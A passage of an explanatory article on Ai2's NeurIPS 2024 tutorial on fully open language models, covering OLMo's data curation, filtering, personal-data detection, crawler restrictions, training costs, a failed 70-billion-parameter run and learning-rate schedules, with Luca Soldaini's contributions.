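# Opening the Language Model Pipeline: Ai2's NeurIPS 2024 tutorial and Luca Soldaini's work behind it

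## The tutorial, its speakers and Soldaini's part

*Opening the Language Model Pipeline* was a tutorial on building a language model, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT, from raw text to finished assistant. Kyle Lo, Akshita Bhagia and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, gave the two-and-a-half-hour tutorial in Vancouver on 10 December 2024, during NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. They drew on their own work on OLMo, a family of language models that Ai2 publishes with their data and code. Luca Soldaini, who led the data side of OLMo with Lo, was not a speaker, but much of what Ai2 had to teach about training data goes back to work the two did together.

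NeurIPS accepted 14 tutorials that year out of 57 proposals, about half of them on large language models. Dai, Chen and Chechik (2024) report in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2024 Tutorials* that reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its speakers, topic and fit with the audience. Reviewers often marked proposals down for expecting too much familiarity with particular software or hardware, which is a risk for a tutorial that relies on one laboratory's tools. NeurIPS scheduled Ai2's tutorial at the same time as six others, three of them also about language models. RBC Borealis (2024), the AI laboratory of the Royal Bank of Canada, later picked it as one of four tutorials worth catching up on.

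In their abstract on NeurIPS's page for *Opening the Language Model Pipeline*, the speakers complain that as language models became valuable products, the makers of the strongest ones stopped disclosing their training data, internal design and development methods. They argue that anyone studying a model's biases and risks needs those details, so the research community must have "powerful, truly open LMs" of its own. They promised examples with open software and data at every stage, along with pitfalls that laboratories don't usually share, and they turned down the optional panel discussion to make room. Lo was blunter, writing "published or not, no secrets" in a social media post that day, which AIhub's *#NeurIPS2024 social media round-up part 1* (2024) reprints.

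Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues had already made this argument in *OLMo*, their paper on Ai2's first model of that name. The tutorial's abstract repeats whole sentences from the paper's abstract, which is available in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing. The paper goes on to present a model, while the tutorial offered a walkthrough for people who might want to build one.

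### The three stages of the pipeline

A language model is a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Building a model means finding good values for those numbers, and the "pipeline" is the sequence of steps used to find them.

Developers first collect text, which in open projects comes mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then discard most of it, removing duplicates, spam, pages in the wrong language and personal details. They count what remains in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

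Pretraining is the long and expensive stage. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the average over all the text of −log *p*(next token | the tokens before it). If the model gives the right token a probability of one in four, the loss on that token is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms); raising the probability to one in two lowers the loss to 0.69. OLMo 2, which Ai2 had released a few weeks before the tutorial, was pretrained on up to five trillion tokens in this way.

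The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a run can resume after a failure and researchers can examine the model partway through training. Towards the end, developers may switch to a much smaller set of better text, a phase now usually called mid-training. In *Opening the LLM pipeline*, a set of notes on the session, Sánchez Hernández (2025) calls this phase "data curriculum" and describes it as a new trend.

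A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Adaptation, or post-training, teaches it to answer. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and then on judgements about which of two responses is better. The best-known method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Adaptation needs far less computing than pretraining, though Lambert has argued that it matters more and more to the quality of the finished model.

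### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers can publish more or less of this work, and the word "open" covers several levels of release. The developer of a closed model keeps everything on its own machines, and outsiders send in text and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and run, inspect or further train the model, but Meta keeps Llama's training text secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

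Soldaini explained the last definition plainly in a talk in Vancouver during the conference, available as Latent Space's *2024 in Open Models* (2024). They said the developer hands over the full recipe instead of a checkpoint to run, and other people can take whichever parts they want for their own models.

A model that answers an exam question correctly may have worked out the answer or memorised it from its training text. Researchers who have that text can search it for the question, while those who have only the weights must look for indirect signs of memorisation. Intermediate checkpoints let researchers study when in training an ability or a bias appeared. With the data and code, they can also change one filter and train the model again, though this is expensive. Dirk Groeneveld, who led the engineering of OLMo's pretraining, calculated in an interview with Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter,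 that the smaller OLMo 2 model took about 200,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A single chip would need almost 23 years.

OLMo 2 was the speakers' own example of full openness. Ai2 (2024) announced it in its newsletter as "the best fully open language model to date", in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and rated it competitive with open-weight models like Llama 3.1 on English-language academic tests. The release covered every stage:

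| Stage | What Ai2 published for OLMo 2 |
|---|---|
| Data | The training text, including Dolmino, the collection for mid-training; the Dolma toolkit for processing text |
| Pretraining | Two generations of training code; the base models at both sizes; intermediate checkpoints |
| Adaptation | The adaptation code; versions of both models that follow instructions |
| Evaluation | The code for running the tests |

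Ai2 has kept to this practice. It later released a larger OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, which its *OLMo 2* page describes as the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, on a set of academic benchmarks. Lo (2026), in *Olmo 3*, an abstract for a talk in Texas, calls the next generation competitive with the best weights-only models of similar size and design. Lambert was less flattering when he left Ai2 in 2026. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models had been influential despite being "obviously" far from the frontier, even among models of their own size. The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. Lo was presenting a new model, while Lambert was explaining why the work had mattered despite the models' weaker performance, so his remark is probably the safer guide to how fully open models compare with others.

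For the tutorial, Ai2 also compiled a list of other people's open work on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Awesome Open (Source) Language Models* (2024), subtitled "Friends of OLMo and their links". Someone at Ai2 created it on the afternoon before the session. To be listed, a project must have released more than a model's weights. The compilers prefer projects that publish the entire pipeline, but they also accept single pieces because they consider these valuable by themselves.

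That rule has some odd-looking results, which show what the speakers meant by open. Meta is on the list for two sets of pretraining code but not for Llama, the most famous downloadable model of the period. Nvidia is listed for software, and Together AI, which sells computing for AI, is listed for RedPajama, its collections of training text. The Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone could download, are missing. The models near the complete end of the range include Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and those of LLM360, a project that also publishes its data preparation and training code.

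The OLMo 2 entry also shows why the compilers wanted the pieces. It links to the Dolmino collection but has no separate line for the main pretraining text. Much of that text came from DCLM, a data project by researchers at several institutions, which has its own entry further down. Soldaini explained in their talk that Ai2 had built on other people's published data. The list kept growing after the conference, and by September 2025 it included a family of German models and a European reference project.

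### Who gave the tutorial, and where Soldaini comes in

The conference programme, the organisers' announcement, Lo's post on the day and Sánchez Hernández all list Lo, Bhagia and Lambert as the speakers, and none lists Soldaini among them. Bhagia also says on her own website that she co-presented the tutorial.

The three seem to have divided the session by specialty. Lo works on training data, and Sánchez Hernández quotes him in the part on data. Lambert ran much of Ai2's adaptation work and later re-recorded the last part. So Bhagia probably presented the middle part, on training, though she has worked on OLMo's data and evaluation as well as its training code.

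Soldaini is connected to the tutorial through their work on OLMo and its training data. They took a doctorate at Georgetown University in 2018 and worked on question answering for Amazon's Alexa before joining Ai2 in 2022, according to the biography for a seminar in Edinburgh (Soldaini, 2024, *OLMo*). When Lambert interviewed his colleagues about OLMo 2, he introduced Lo and Soldaini as the project's two "data leads", with Groeneveld in charge of pretraining and himself as the fourth lead. Soldaini is also first author on the paper about Dolma, the open corpus of three trillion tokens that Ai2 built for the first OLMo, and Bhagia is third. Soldaini and the three speakers all co-wrote the first OLMo paper.

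They were also there at the start. Soldaini dates the project to 2 February 2023, when 40 or 50 Ai2 researchers spent half a day working out what a language model of their own might look like. Lo remembers people working on it alongside projects they had already promised to finish, with only some processors from the chip maker AMD for computing power. Lambert, who was not yet at Ai2, met Soldaini that summer at a conference in Hawaii, where Lambert was giving a tutorial on RLHF. He joined partly because Soldaini told him Ai2 was hiring.

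Soldaini's own appearance in Vancouver was at Latent Space LIVE, a one-day event that the podcast Latent Space organised alongside NeurIPS, with about 200 people attending in person and more than 2,200 watching online. Soldaini reviewed the year in open models and argued for publishing the whole recipe. The talk is easy to confuse with the tutorial because the podcast's introduction credits it to both Soldaini and Lambert, but in the transcript Soldaini delivers it alone. Their nearest equivalent to the tutorial came later, in *OLMo & Friends*, a keynote at a workshop of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. In the abstract, Soldaini promises lessons from two years of building a fully open model and makes the same complaint about secrecy.

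The group has since broken up. In 2026 GeekWire reported that Soldaini, Lo and Groeneveld had moved to Microsoft to join the team that its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, set up to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. Lambert left Ai2 the same year and plans to keep working on open models.

### What survives of the session

The speakers published their slides as well as the abstract and the list on GitHub. When Lambert linked to the slides a few weeks later, he wrote that the full tutorial had "no recording yet", so what the speakers said is known mainly from secondhand accounts.

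The fullest account is by Manuel Sánchez Hernández, who published his notes on 3 January 2025. He lives in Barcelona and, according to his website, has worked in machine learning for more than 15 years, including time leading the machine-learning organisation at Adevinta, an online marketplace company. His notes follow the session from data through training to adaptation and include details that an abstract would leave out, such as recommended settings, rough costs and several of the speakers' charts.

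Sánchez Hernández compressed the two and a half hours into a few pages of notes and added remarks of his own, without always marking which are his. In one place he says that a human chooses the better answer in a training pair, which is how the method began. But Lambert writes that Ai2 bought no human data for Tülu 3, its adaptation recipe of November 2024, and Sánchez Hernández mentions a few lines later that GPT-4 can do the judging.

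Such a check is possible for adaptation because Lambert recorded his part again, as Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025). The video runs more than 50 minutes and covers the choice of prompts, three kinds of training and the open questions. He also added material, so he may not have made every point in the video in Vancouver. The data and pretraining parts have no second version. Ai2's papers document the methods at far greater length than any talk could, but Sánchez Hernández's notes are the main source for what Lo and Bhagia said about them at the tutorial.

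## Preparing the training data in the open

The tutorial started with data, which Sánchez Hernández, in *Opening the LLM pipeline*, divides into acquiring text, transforming it and evaluating the result, followed by mid-training. Ai2's best-documented example is Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo. In *Dolma* (2024), Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues recorded what each filter removed and why they chose it. The paper won a Best Resource Paper Award at ACL, a major conference on language and computing.

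### Acquiring text

Developers usually get web text with a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves them. The speakers warned that this fails in several ways. Many pages stay nearly empty until a browser runs their JavaScript code, and each site's code is different, so developers may have to handle sites one at a time. The saved page also mixes the article with menus and other clutter, and software can only estimate which part is the article. PDFs are often worse because the file mainly records where characters sit on the page, so software can easily scramble columns or tables. A scanned PDF contains only a picture of the text.

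Ai2 avoided much of this work in Dolma by using text that other people had collected. The web pages came from 25 of Common Crawl's 97 snapshots, the code from a collection of permissively licensed GitHub projects, and the Reddit posts from the Pushshift archive. Soldaini and Lo had already cleaned the academic papers for an earlier dataset.

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
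|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| GitHub | Code | 210 | 411 |
| Reddit | Social media | 377 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | Academic papers | 38.8 | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg | Books | 0.056 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia, Wikibooks | Encyclopedic | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | | 4,367 | 3,059 |

### Filtering and deduplication

According to Sánchez Hernández, the speakers put the usual reduction from filtering and deduplication at about 65-fold. At that rate, a developer who wants three trillion tokens must start with about 195 trillion. Dolma shrank less, from about 200 terabytes to 11, or roughly 18-fold. Its web text went through these steps:

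| Step | What it removes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Pages with an English score below 0.5 | 61.7% of the data |
| Common paragraphs | Mostly menus and page headers | About 70% of paragraphs |
| Repeated addresses | Later copies of the same page | 53.2% of documents |
| Repeated documents | Identical text at different addresses | 14.9% of the remaining documents |
| Quality rules | Text that breaks rules from two earlier projects | 15.2% and 22.7% of characters |
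| Toxicity | Sentences that score as hateful or sexual | 5.5–7.3% of the text |
| Repeated paragraphs | Boilerplate, such as an author's byline | 18.7% of paragraphs |

Comparing billions of pages with one another would take too long, so Soldaini and colleagues used a Bloom filter for the last three rounds of deduplication. The program converts each item into several positions in a long row of bits and switches those bits on. If all the bits for a later item are already on, that item is probably a duplicate, and the program discards it. This method occasionally discards something new, but it doesn't require storing the earlier texts.

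The filters overlapped much less than Ai2 expected. A page that failed one often passed the others, so together they removed more text than Ai2 had planned for. It had taken only enough snapshots to reach its target size after a tenfold reduction. Because it needed the tokens, Ai2 chose a lenient threshold for the toxicity filter, even though a strict one, which removed 29–35% of the text, generally gave better models.

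For decisions like these, the speakers recommended fastText, a library for training small text classifiers that are fast enough to run over a whole crawl. A developer supplies examples of text to keep and text to discard, and the classifier learns which words and word fragments distinguish them. In Dolma, Ai2 used fastText to recognise English text and toxic sentences, but filtered for quality with fixed rules, such as dropping paragraphs that don't end in punctuation.

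By the time of OLMo 2, Ai2 was also using classifiers to judge quality. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes one, borrowed from the DCLM project, that was trained with Reddit explanations and demonstrations for training chatbots as examples of good text, and random web pages as examples of bad text. The classifier therefore favors text that resembles a Reddit explanation or a chatbot's answer, and a whole subject can score badly if people write about it in another style. The speakers gave material related to high school as an example of what such filters can remove. Soldaini and colleagues had made a similar point in a footnote to *Dolma*, calling the criteria behind quality filters "inherently ideological".

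### Finding personal data

The other failure the speakers covered concerns personal data. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) compared simple pattern matching with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines pattern matching with machine learning. They ran both on C4, a Google corpus of web text, and checked 200 detections of each kind by hand.

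Presidio was right about 99% of the email addresses it reported and 95.5% of the phone numbers, compared with 74.5% and 67.5% for the patterns. Both did badly on almost everything else. Presidio was right about 26% of IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet, and 2.5% of credit card numbers, compared with 38.5% and 0.5% for the patterns. None of the supposed US social security numbers in the sample were real. A program can't easily distinguish such numbers from book and product numbers. These percentages also leave out whatever the tools missed, which nobody could count without reading the corpus.

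Presidio was too slow for a corpus of Dolma's size, so Ai2 used patterns instead, and only for email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. The program replaced each match with a placeholder if a page had five or fewer, and deleted the page if it had more. This affected about 0.02% of documents.

Later tests suggest that Dolma's phone number filter worked poorly. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) used the Pile, an older open corpus, to test the detectors they say Ai2 applied to Dolma. Nearly all the phone numbers these detectors flagged were false positives, and they could not recognise American numbers written with the +1 prefix. The researchers' own improved detector was still right only about 30% of the time.

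The same researchers then tested whether models repeat personal information from their training data. They took 483 real examples from the Pile and gave Pythia models, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, up to 80 of the tokens before each one. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, and even one with 160 million completed 2.7%. The researchers needed the training text to run this test. They did not test OLMo, so the results show a risk for models trained on Dolma but do not measure it.

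### Testing data on small models

Developers can't tell whether a filter helps until they train a model on its output, and training a full-size model for every decision would cost too much. The speakers advised testing each group of data separately, starting with a smaller model. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, changing one decision at a time, and compared the results on eight sets of test questions.

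Some results were hard to predict. The punctuation rule alone worked better than the full set of C4 rules it came from, and adding another project's rules to it helped further. Reddit comments worked better as separate documents than joined into conversations, perhaps because the formatting that joined them was artificial.

Results from small models can also mislead, because a test may be too hard for them to show any difference. Ai2's finished OLMo-1B scored 34.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions that usually offer four answers. A Pythia model of similar size scored 33.1% after training on just over a tenth as many tokens. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short passage, OLMo-1B scored 62.5% and the Pythia model 44.7%. ARC-Challenge alone would have shown almost no benefit from the extra text.

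Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next, so a small lead may be luck. In the talk *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Ai2 researcher Heineman (2026) presents a way to choose benchmarks that avoid both problems. For each benchmark, he divides the largest difference between models' scores by how much a model's score varies over its last checkpoints. Benchmarks with a high ratio are better for predicting from small models which data will work best at full size.

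For the smallest models, Ai2 now measures the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. The measure, bits per byte, is −log₂ *p*(correct answer) divided by the answer's length in bytes. It improves as the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, even while the model still picks a wrong one.

The choice of text to predict also matters. In one comparison in Heineman, a model trained on Olmo 3's data was worse at predicting ordinary web text from C4 than a model trained on OLMo 2's, but better at mathematics and code, so judging by web text alone would have favored the older data.

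### Mid-training

Mid-training lets developers use good text that is too scarce to fill a whole training run. Of the 50 billion tokens that Ai2 drew from Dolmino for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 47% were strictly filtered web pages, 21% mathematics and 17% FLAN, a set of language tasks written as instructions. The rest came from Wikipedia, academic papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Nearly all the mathematics was synthetic, and other language models wrote or rewrote much of it.

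Walsh and colleagues ran 19 short trials to choose the mathematics data without using much compute. The trials mixed a candidate source with ordinary web text, often in about equal parts. One candidate, TinyGSM, contained school math problems with answers written as computer code. Training on it lowered the model's score on 200 test problems from 28.5% to 25%, but the score rose to 65.5% with a version whose answers another model had rewritten in ordinary language.

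Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.9, above the 13-billion-parameter model's 58.9 before mid-training. The larger model then rose to 68.3. These are large gains for a phase that took 5–10% of the computing, but nearly two-thirds of the smaller model's average gain came from two tests. Its score rose from 24.1 to 67.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.7 to 60.8 on DROP, a reading test.

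Dolmino includes GSM8K's training questions and thousands of copies with the numbers changed, so the model had been trained on the same kind of problem. Scores on three other tests that Ai2 had not used to guide development rose by only 3.4 to 5.8 points, which is probably a fairer guide to the general improvement.

Better data explains only part of the gain from mid-training, because Ai2 also reduces the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, to zero in this phase. When Walsh and colleagues did this with ordinary pretraining text, the average on one group of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0. The best of their early mid-training mixtures reached 75.7, so most of the improvement needed no special data. On tests where the model writes its own answer, the average rose from 63.2 to only 64.5 with ordinary text, but to 70.2 with the best mixture.

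### What changed with Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, Ai2 stopped relying on DCLM for web text and processed Common Crawl's pages itself. According to Heineman, Ai2 started with 255 billion documents and had 39 billion left after filtering by language, web address and personal data, then 10 billion after deduplication. The new tools also catch near-copies, which Dolma's exact matching of web pages missed.

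Ai2 then sorted the pages by topic and searched for the best proportions. It trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on random mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its mixture, and used the formula to pick the final mixture. Better documents were also more likely to appear more than once. Ai2 cut mid-training to about 1% of the training budget, on roughly 100 billion tokens, and added worked examples of reasoning through mathematics and programming problems.

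In 2026 Ai2's researchers followed this with Olmix, a method for updating the proportions as sources change during a project. Repeating the whole search after every change takes a lot of compute. When a source is added, Olmix can keep the old sources in the same proportions to one another and search only for how much of the new source to add.

### Whether open data is running out

At the tutorial, Lo said that the field was running out of open data, though not of data overall. He cited *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which studied the websites behind the C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb corpora. The study covered about 14,000 sites, made up of nearly 4,000 of the largest contributors and a random sample of 10,000 others. For each site, the researchers collected monthly copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. A site's owner uses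 robots.txt to list the crawlers that may not visit, but the file has no legal force.

Restrictions rose sharply after mid-2023, when OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that site owners could block. Within a year, the share of text from sites that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7% across the three corpora. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted much more of the text, 45–55%, though most crawlers ignore them.

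These figures overstate the immediate loss to open projects, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only OpenAI. Among C4's largest sites, owners barred OpenAI's crawler from 25.9% of the text and Common Crawl's from 13.3%. New restrictions also don't remove pages from corpora that are already published. Open projects mainly lose newer text, especially news and forum posts.

Soldaini's experience suggests that robots.txt files don't show all the blocking that crawlers encounter. In the Latent Space talk, they described an Ai2 project to find out what a crawler could still collect if it followed the web's established rules. Many sites blocked the crawler without declaring it in robots.txt, and some even blocked it from reading that file. Soldaini suspected, but gave no evidence from site owners, that some owners didn't know about the blocking because it came from services such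 as Cloudflare that they had hired to keep their sites running smoothly.

They argued that blocking favours companies with a head start, usually the closed laboratories. Those companies keep what they collected earlier, while newcomers must go without or collect it "in a sketchy way". The argument is convincing for material that only the early companies have, but weaker for pages in Common Crawl's older snapshots, which newcomers can still download. Longpre and colleagues also found that robots.txt files often omit less famous developers, which gives some newcomers an advantage. But sites that blocked any AI organisation blocked Common Crawl 83.4% of the time, so the archive that open projects depend on is blocked almost as often as OpenAI.

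### Consent and copyright

Site owners have good reasons to block crawlers. They didn't publish their work to train AI, and a model may compete with them for readers. Longpre and colleagues don't assume that owners consented just because they hadn't blocked crawlers before. They expect small publishers without the means to protect themselves may move behind logins or leave the web. They suggest letting owners state which uses of a page they allow, such as only search or non-commercial AI, instead of making them list every crawler by name. Subramani and colleagues went further in their 2023 work on personal data and asked that people be able to opt in.

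Ai2 consulted legal and ethics experts while building Dolma and left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledged that Dolma's web pages may still contain copyrighted work, and said no tool could reliably find it at that scale. They considered the law on training largely unsettled in early 2024. Part of their defence was that their sources were already public and other developers already trained on them. This is a better argument that Dolma adds little harm than that Ai2 had permission to use the work.

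Publishing the corpus lets copyright holders search it for their own work, which closed laboratories don't allow, and Ai2 provides a form for requesting removal. But removing a work later doesn't delete it from copies people have already downloaded. Publication also exposes open projects to complaints that closed ones can avoid. Copyright holders have already used US takedown notices against the Pile.

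Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), including Soldaini, tried to avoid the dispute in *The Common Pile v0.1* by using only text in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. The team gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, code, research papers and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. People often repost work under a licence they had no right to give, so the team excluded sources whose licences it couldn't trust. For web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.

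The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, on one and two trillion tokens, and found them comparable to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size with similar training budgets. This shows that a useful model doesn't need unlicensed text, although the Llama models were weak comparisons by 2025. In Ai2's tests, even the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 54.1, against 62.9 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which had trained on about four trillion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues also excluded text written by models that had trained on unlicensed work, a rule that would probably exclude most of Dolmino's mathematics. An open licence also doesn't prove consent to AI training, since many authors chose theirs without having it in mind.

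Ai2's FlexOlmo, also from 2025, lets data owners contribute to a model without handing over their text. Each owner trains an extra component, called an expert, on private data alongside a shared public model, and gives Ai2 only the resulting weights. Anyone running the combined model can later switch off an expert to remove that owner's contribution without retraining. Adding the experts improved average scores on 31 tasks by 41% relative to the public model alone, though Ai2 used stand-ins for private collections in these tests. The method gives owners more control, but the resulting model isn't fully open because outsiders can't inspect the text used to train a private expert.

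## Training the model and adapting it

### What a training run costs

With the text ready, a developer has to decide how large a model to train and on how many tokens. *Opening the LLM pipeline* gives two rules of thumb. The first is that training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes *C* ≈ 6*ND* operations. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. The second rule, *D* ≈ 20*N*, comes from the Chinchilla experiments, in which DeepMind researchers looked for the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing.

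The speakers' example was a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens, slightly more than the Chinchilla rule's 140 billion. Training it takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹¹), or about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, which they priced at about $10,000. In his interview with Interconnects, Groeneveld said that Ai2 trained a model of this size at about 7,000 tokens per second on each H100 chip. That is about 290 trillion operations per second. At that speed the run would take about 6,000 chip-hours, so $10,000 works out to about $1.70 per chip-hour.

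This price assumes one run that works the first time. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3. Counting only the final runs would understate the total about fivefold.

Ai2 also trained its real models for much longer than the example. Walsh and colleagues put the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at 4.05 trillion tokens, about 29 times the Chinchilla guide. At the tutorial's rate that would cost about $270,000 and take about 160,000 chip-hours. (Groeneveld's figure of 200,000 hours assumed five trillion tokens.)

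Developers train small models for longer than the guide recommends because the guide covers only the cost of training. A finished model needs about 2*N* operations for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. If many people will use the model, the longer training can save the developer money overall. The model keeps improving, though each extra token helps less.

Other developers have trained models on far more tokens than Ai2. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 6 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, which is about 4,500 tokens per parameter for Qwen. Qwen averaged 67.2 on Ai2's mathematics tests, and Olmo averaged 54.6. The two models learned from different data, so the extra tokens may explain only part of that gap.

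### The architecture

OLMo, like most language models, is a transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The smaller OLMo 2 has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the current token's query with the earlier keys, and uses the results to set how much of each value to take. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

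The speakers showed several successful models with different dimensions and kinds of attention, so there is no single correct design. Some choices had become common, including rotary positional embeddings and SwiGLU, a smooth function used in the feed-forward step. Rotary positional embeddings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, which lets the model take account of the distance between tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 also used grouped-query attention, in which 40 sets of queries share 8 sets of keys and values to save memory when the model runs.

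The speakers also recommended mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Ai2 had built a small one, OLMoE, but kept OLMo 2 dense, so every token uses the whole network. Groeneveld explained that a larger mixture-of-experts model would have needed difficult engineering, and that other researchers find dense models easier to train further and modify.

### The 70-billion-parameter run that failed

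In early 2024, Ai2 tried to train a model with 70 billion parameters, but it stopped improving after about 1.3 or 1.4 trillion tokens.

The team saw two warning signs. The loss jumped more and more often, although the model recovered quickly each time. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly small changes to the model's weights affect the loss, also rose slowly. Whenever it reached about 0.4, training broke down. The team lowered the learning rate and tried larger batches of text, but these changes only delayed the next breakdown.

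Experiments at 70 billion parameters cost too much to repeat many times. Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model trained successfully but had the same two symptoms, so Groeneveld's team could change something in it and see within about 12 hours whether the symptoms improved. The team could also compare it with LLM360's Amber, which showed neither symptom. Because LLM360 had published Amber's data and setup, Ai2 could test the differences between the two models one or two at a time.

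The training text caused some of the instability. Batches that caused gradient spikes often contained long repeated sequences, so Ai2 removed documents in which a short run of tokens appeared 32 or more times in a row. This prevented many spikes but had no effect on the gradient's slow growth. The same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one.

The other repairs changed the model and its training settings. Walsh and colleagues measured their effect with a spike score, the percentage of readings at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000.

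| Change | What it does | Spike score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler initialisation | Draws all the starting weights from one distribution, instead of giving later layers smaller values | 0.40 → 0.03 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales a list of numbers by its root mean square | No difference from the previous method |
| Moved layer norm, with QK-norm | Rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward step instead of the input; also rescales queries and keys before comparing them | 0.108 → 0.069 |
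| No weight decay on embeddings | Stops shrinking the embeddings slightly at every step | 0.16 → 0.092 |

Sánchez Hernández lists RMSNorm among the remedies, but Ai2 adopted it because it was a safe standard choice. Moving the layer norm and adding QK-norm helped only when Ai2 did both. Weight decay normally keeps weights from growing too large, but it had made the embeddings so small that they produced large gradients in the early layers.

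The problem with the old initialisation would have been hard to detect in a short trial. According to Groeneveld, it works better than the simple one for a long time, and a 7-billion-parameter model may train on two trillion tokens before trouble appears. To see the difference quickly, Ai2 provoked spikes by shortening the initial period in which the learning rate rises. The improvement in the table therefore comes from an unusually harsh test and can't be added to the other improvements.

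Ai2 later used the repaired recipe to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 6.6 trillion tokens. This is good evidence that the repairs work over long runs, though the model was less than half the size of the one that failed. Groeneveld didn't know whether every change was necessary, and hoped to undo some of them for Olmo 3 in case they were reducing performance.

### The learning-rate schedule

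According to Sánchez Hernández's notes, the learning rate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 10 billion tokens, falls along a cosine curve to 5 × 10⁻⁵ over the following trillions, and drops to zero over the last 50 billion.

This closely matches the recipe for the smaller OLMo 2. Walsh and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps (8.4 billion tokens, at about 4.2 million a step). They set the cosine curve to reach a tenth of its peak after five trillion tokens but stopped it at four trillion, when the rate would be about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. They then lowered the rate linearly to zero during mid-training.

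Ai2 compared peak learning rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴ and found almost no difference once the rate had fallen to zero. The higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but the lower rates eventually overtook them. For the two lowest rates, this happened only after more than 200 billion tokens, so Ai2 would have picked the wrong rate from a shorter trial. After two trillion tokens of pretraining and the final decay, peaks of 3 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ gave average scores of 73.8 and 73.9. A peak of 30 × 10⁻⁴ made training unstable almost immediately.

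Ai2 trained on the last 50 billion tokens in three separate runs, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights. Across six data mixtures, this raised the mean score on a group of multiple-choice tests by 0.3 to 2 points over the best single run. For one mixture, however, the score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 60.5% to 43%.

The speakers also gave advice on keeping the chips busy. Hundreds of chips have to finish each step together, so if one process pauses to clear unused memory, all the others wait. Ai2 made every process clear its memory at the same time. Better chips and software have sped up training much more. Groeneveld said Ai2's first complete 7-billion-parameter run took 35 days, and Ai2 could now train the same model in three.

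### Supervised fine-tuning

For adaptation, the speakers advised choosing the target tasks and their tests, then collecting prompts that represent those tasks. They suggested about a million prompts for supervised fine-tuning, another million for direct preference optimization (DPO), and 10,000 to 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 follows these three stages in the same order. Ai2 applied it first to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and then to OLMo 2.

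Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. Sánchez Hernández credits this step with about 80% of the gain on many tasks. Developers usually begin with a mix of existing datasets, test the resulting model, and then write new examples for the skills on which it does poorly.

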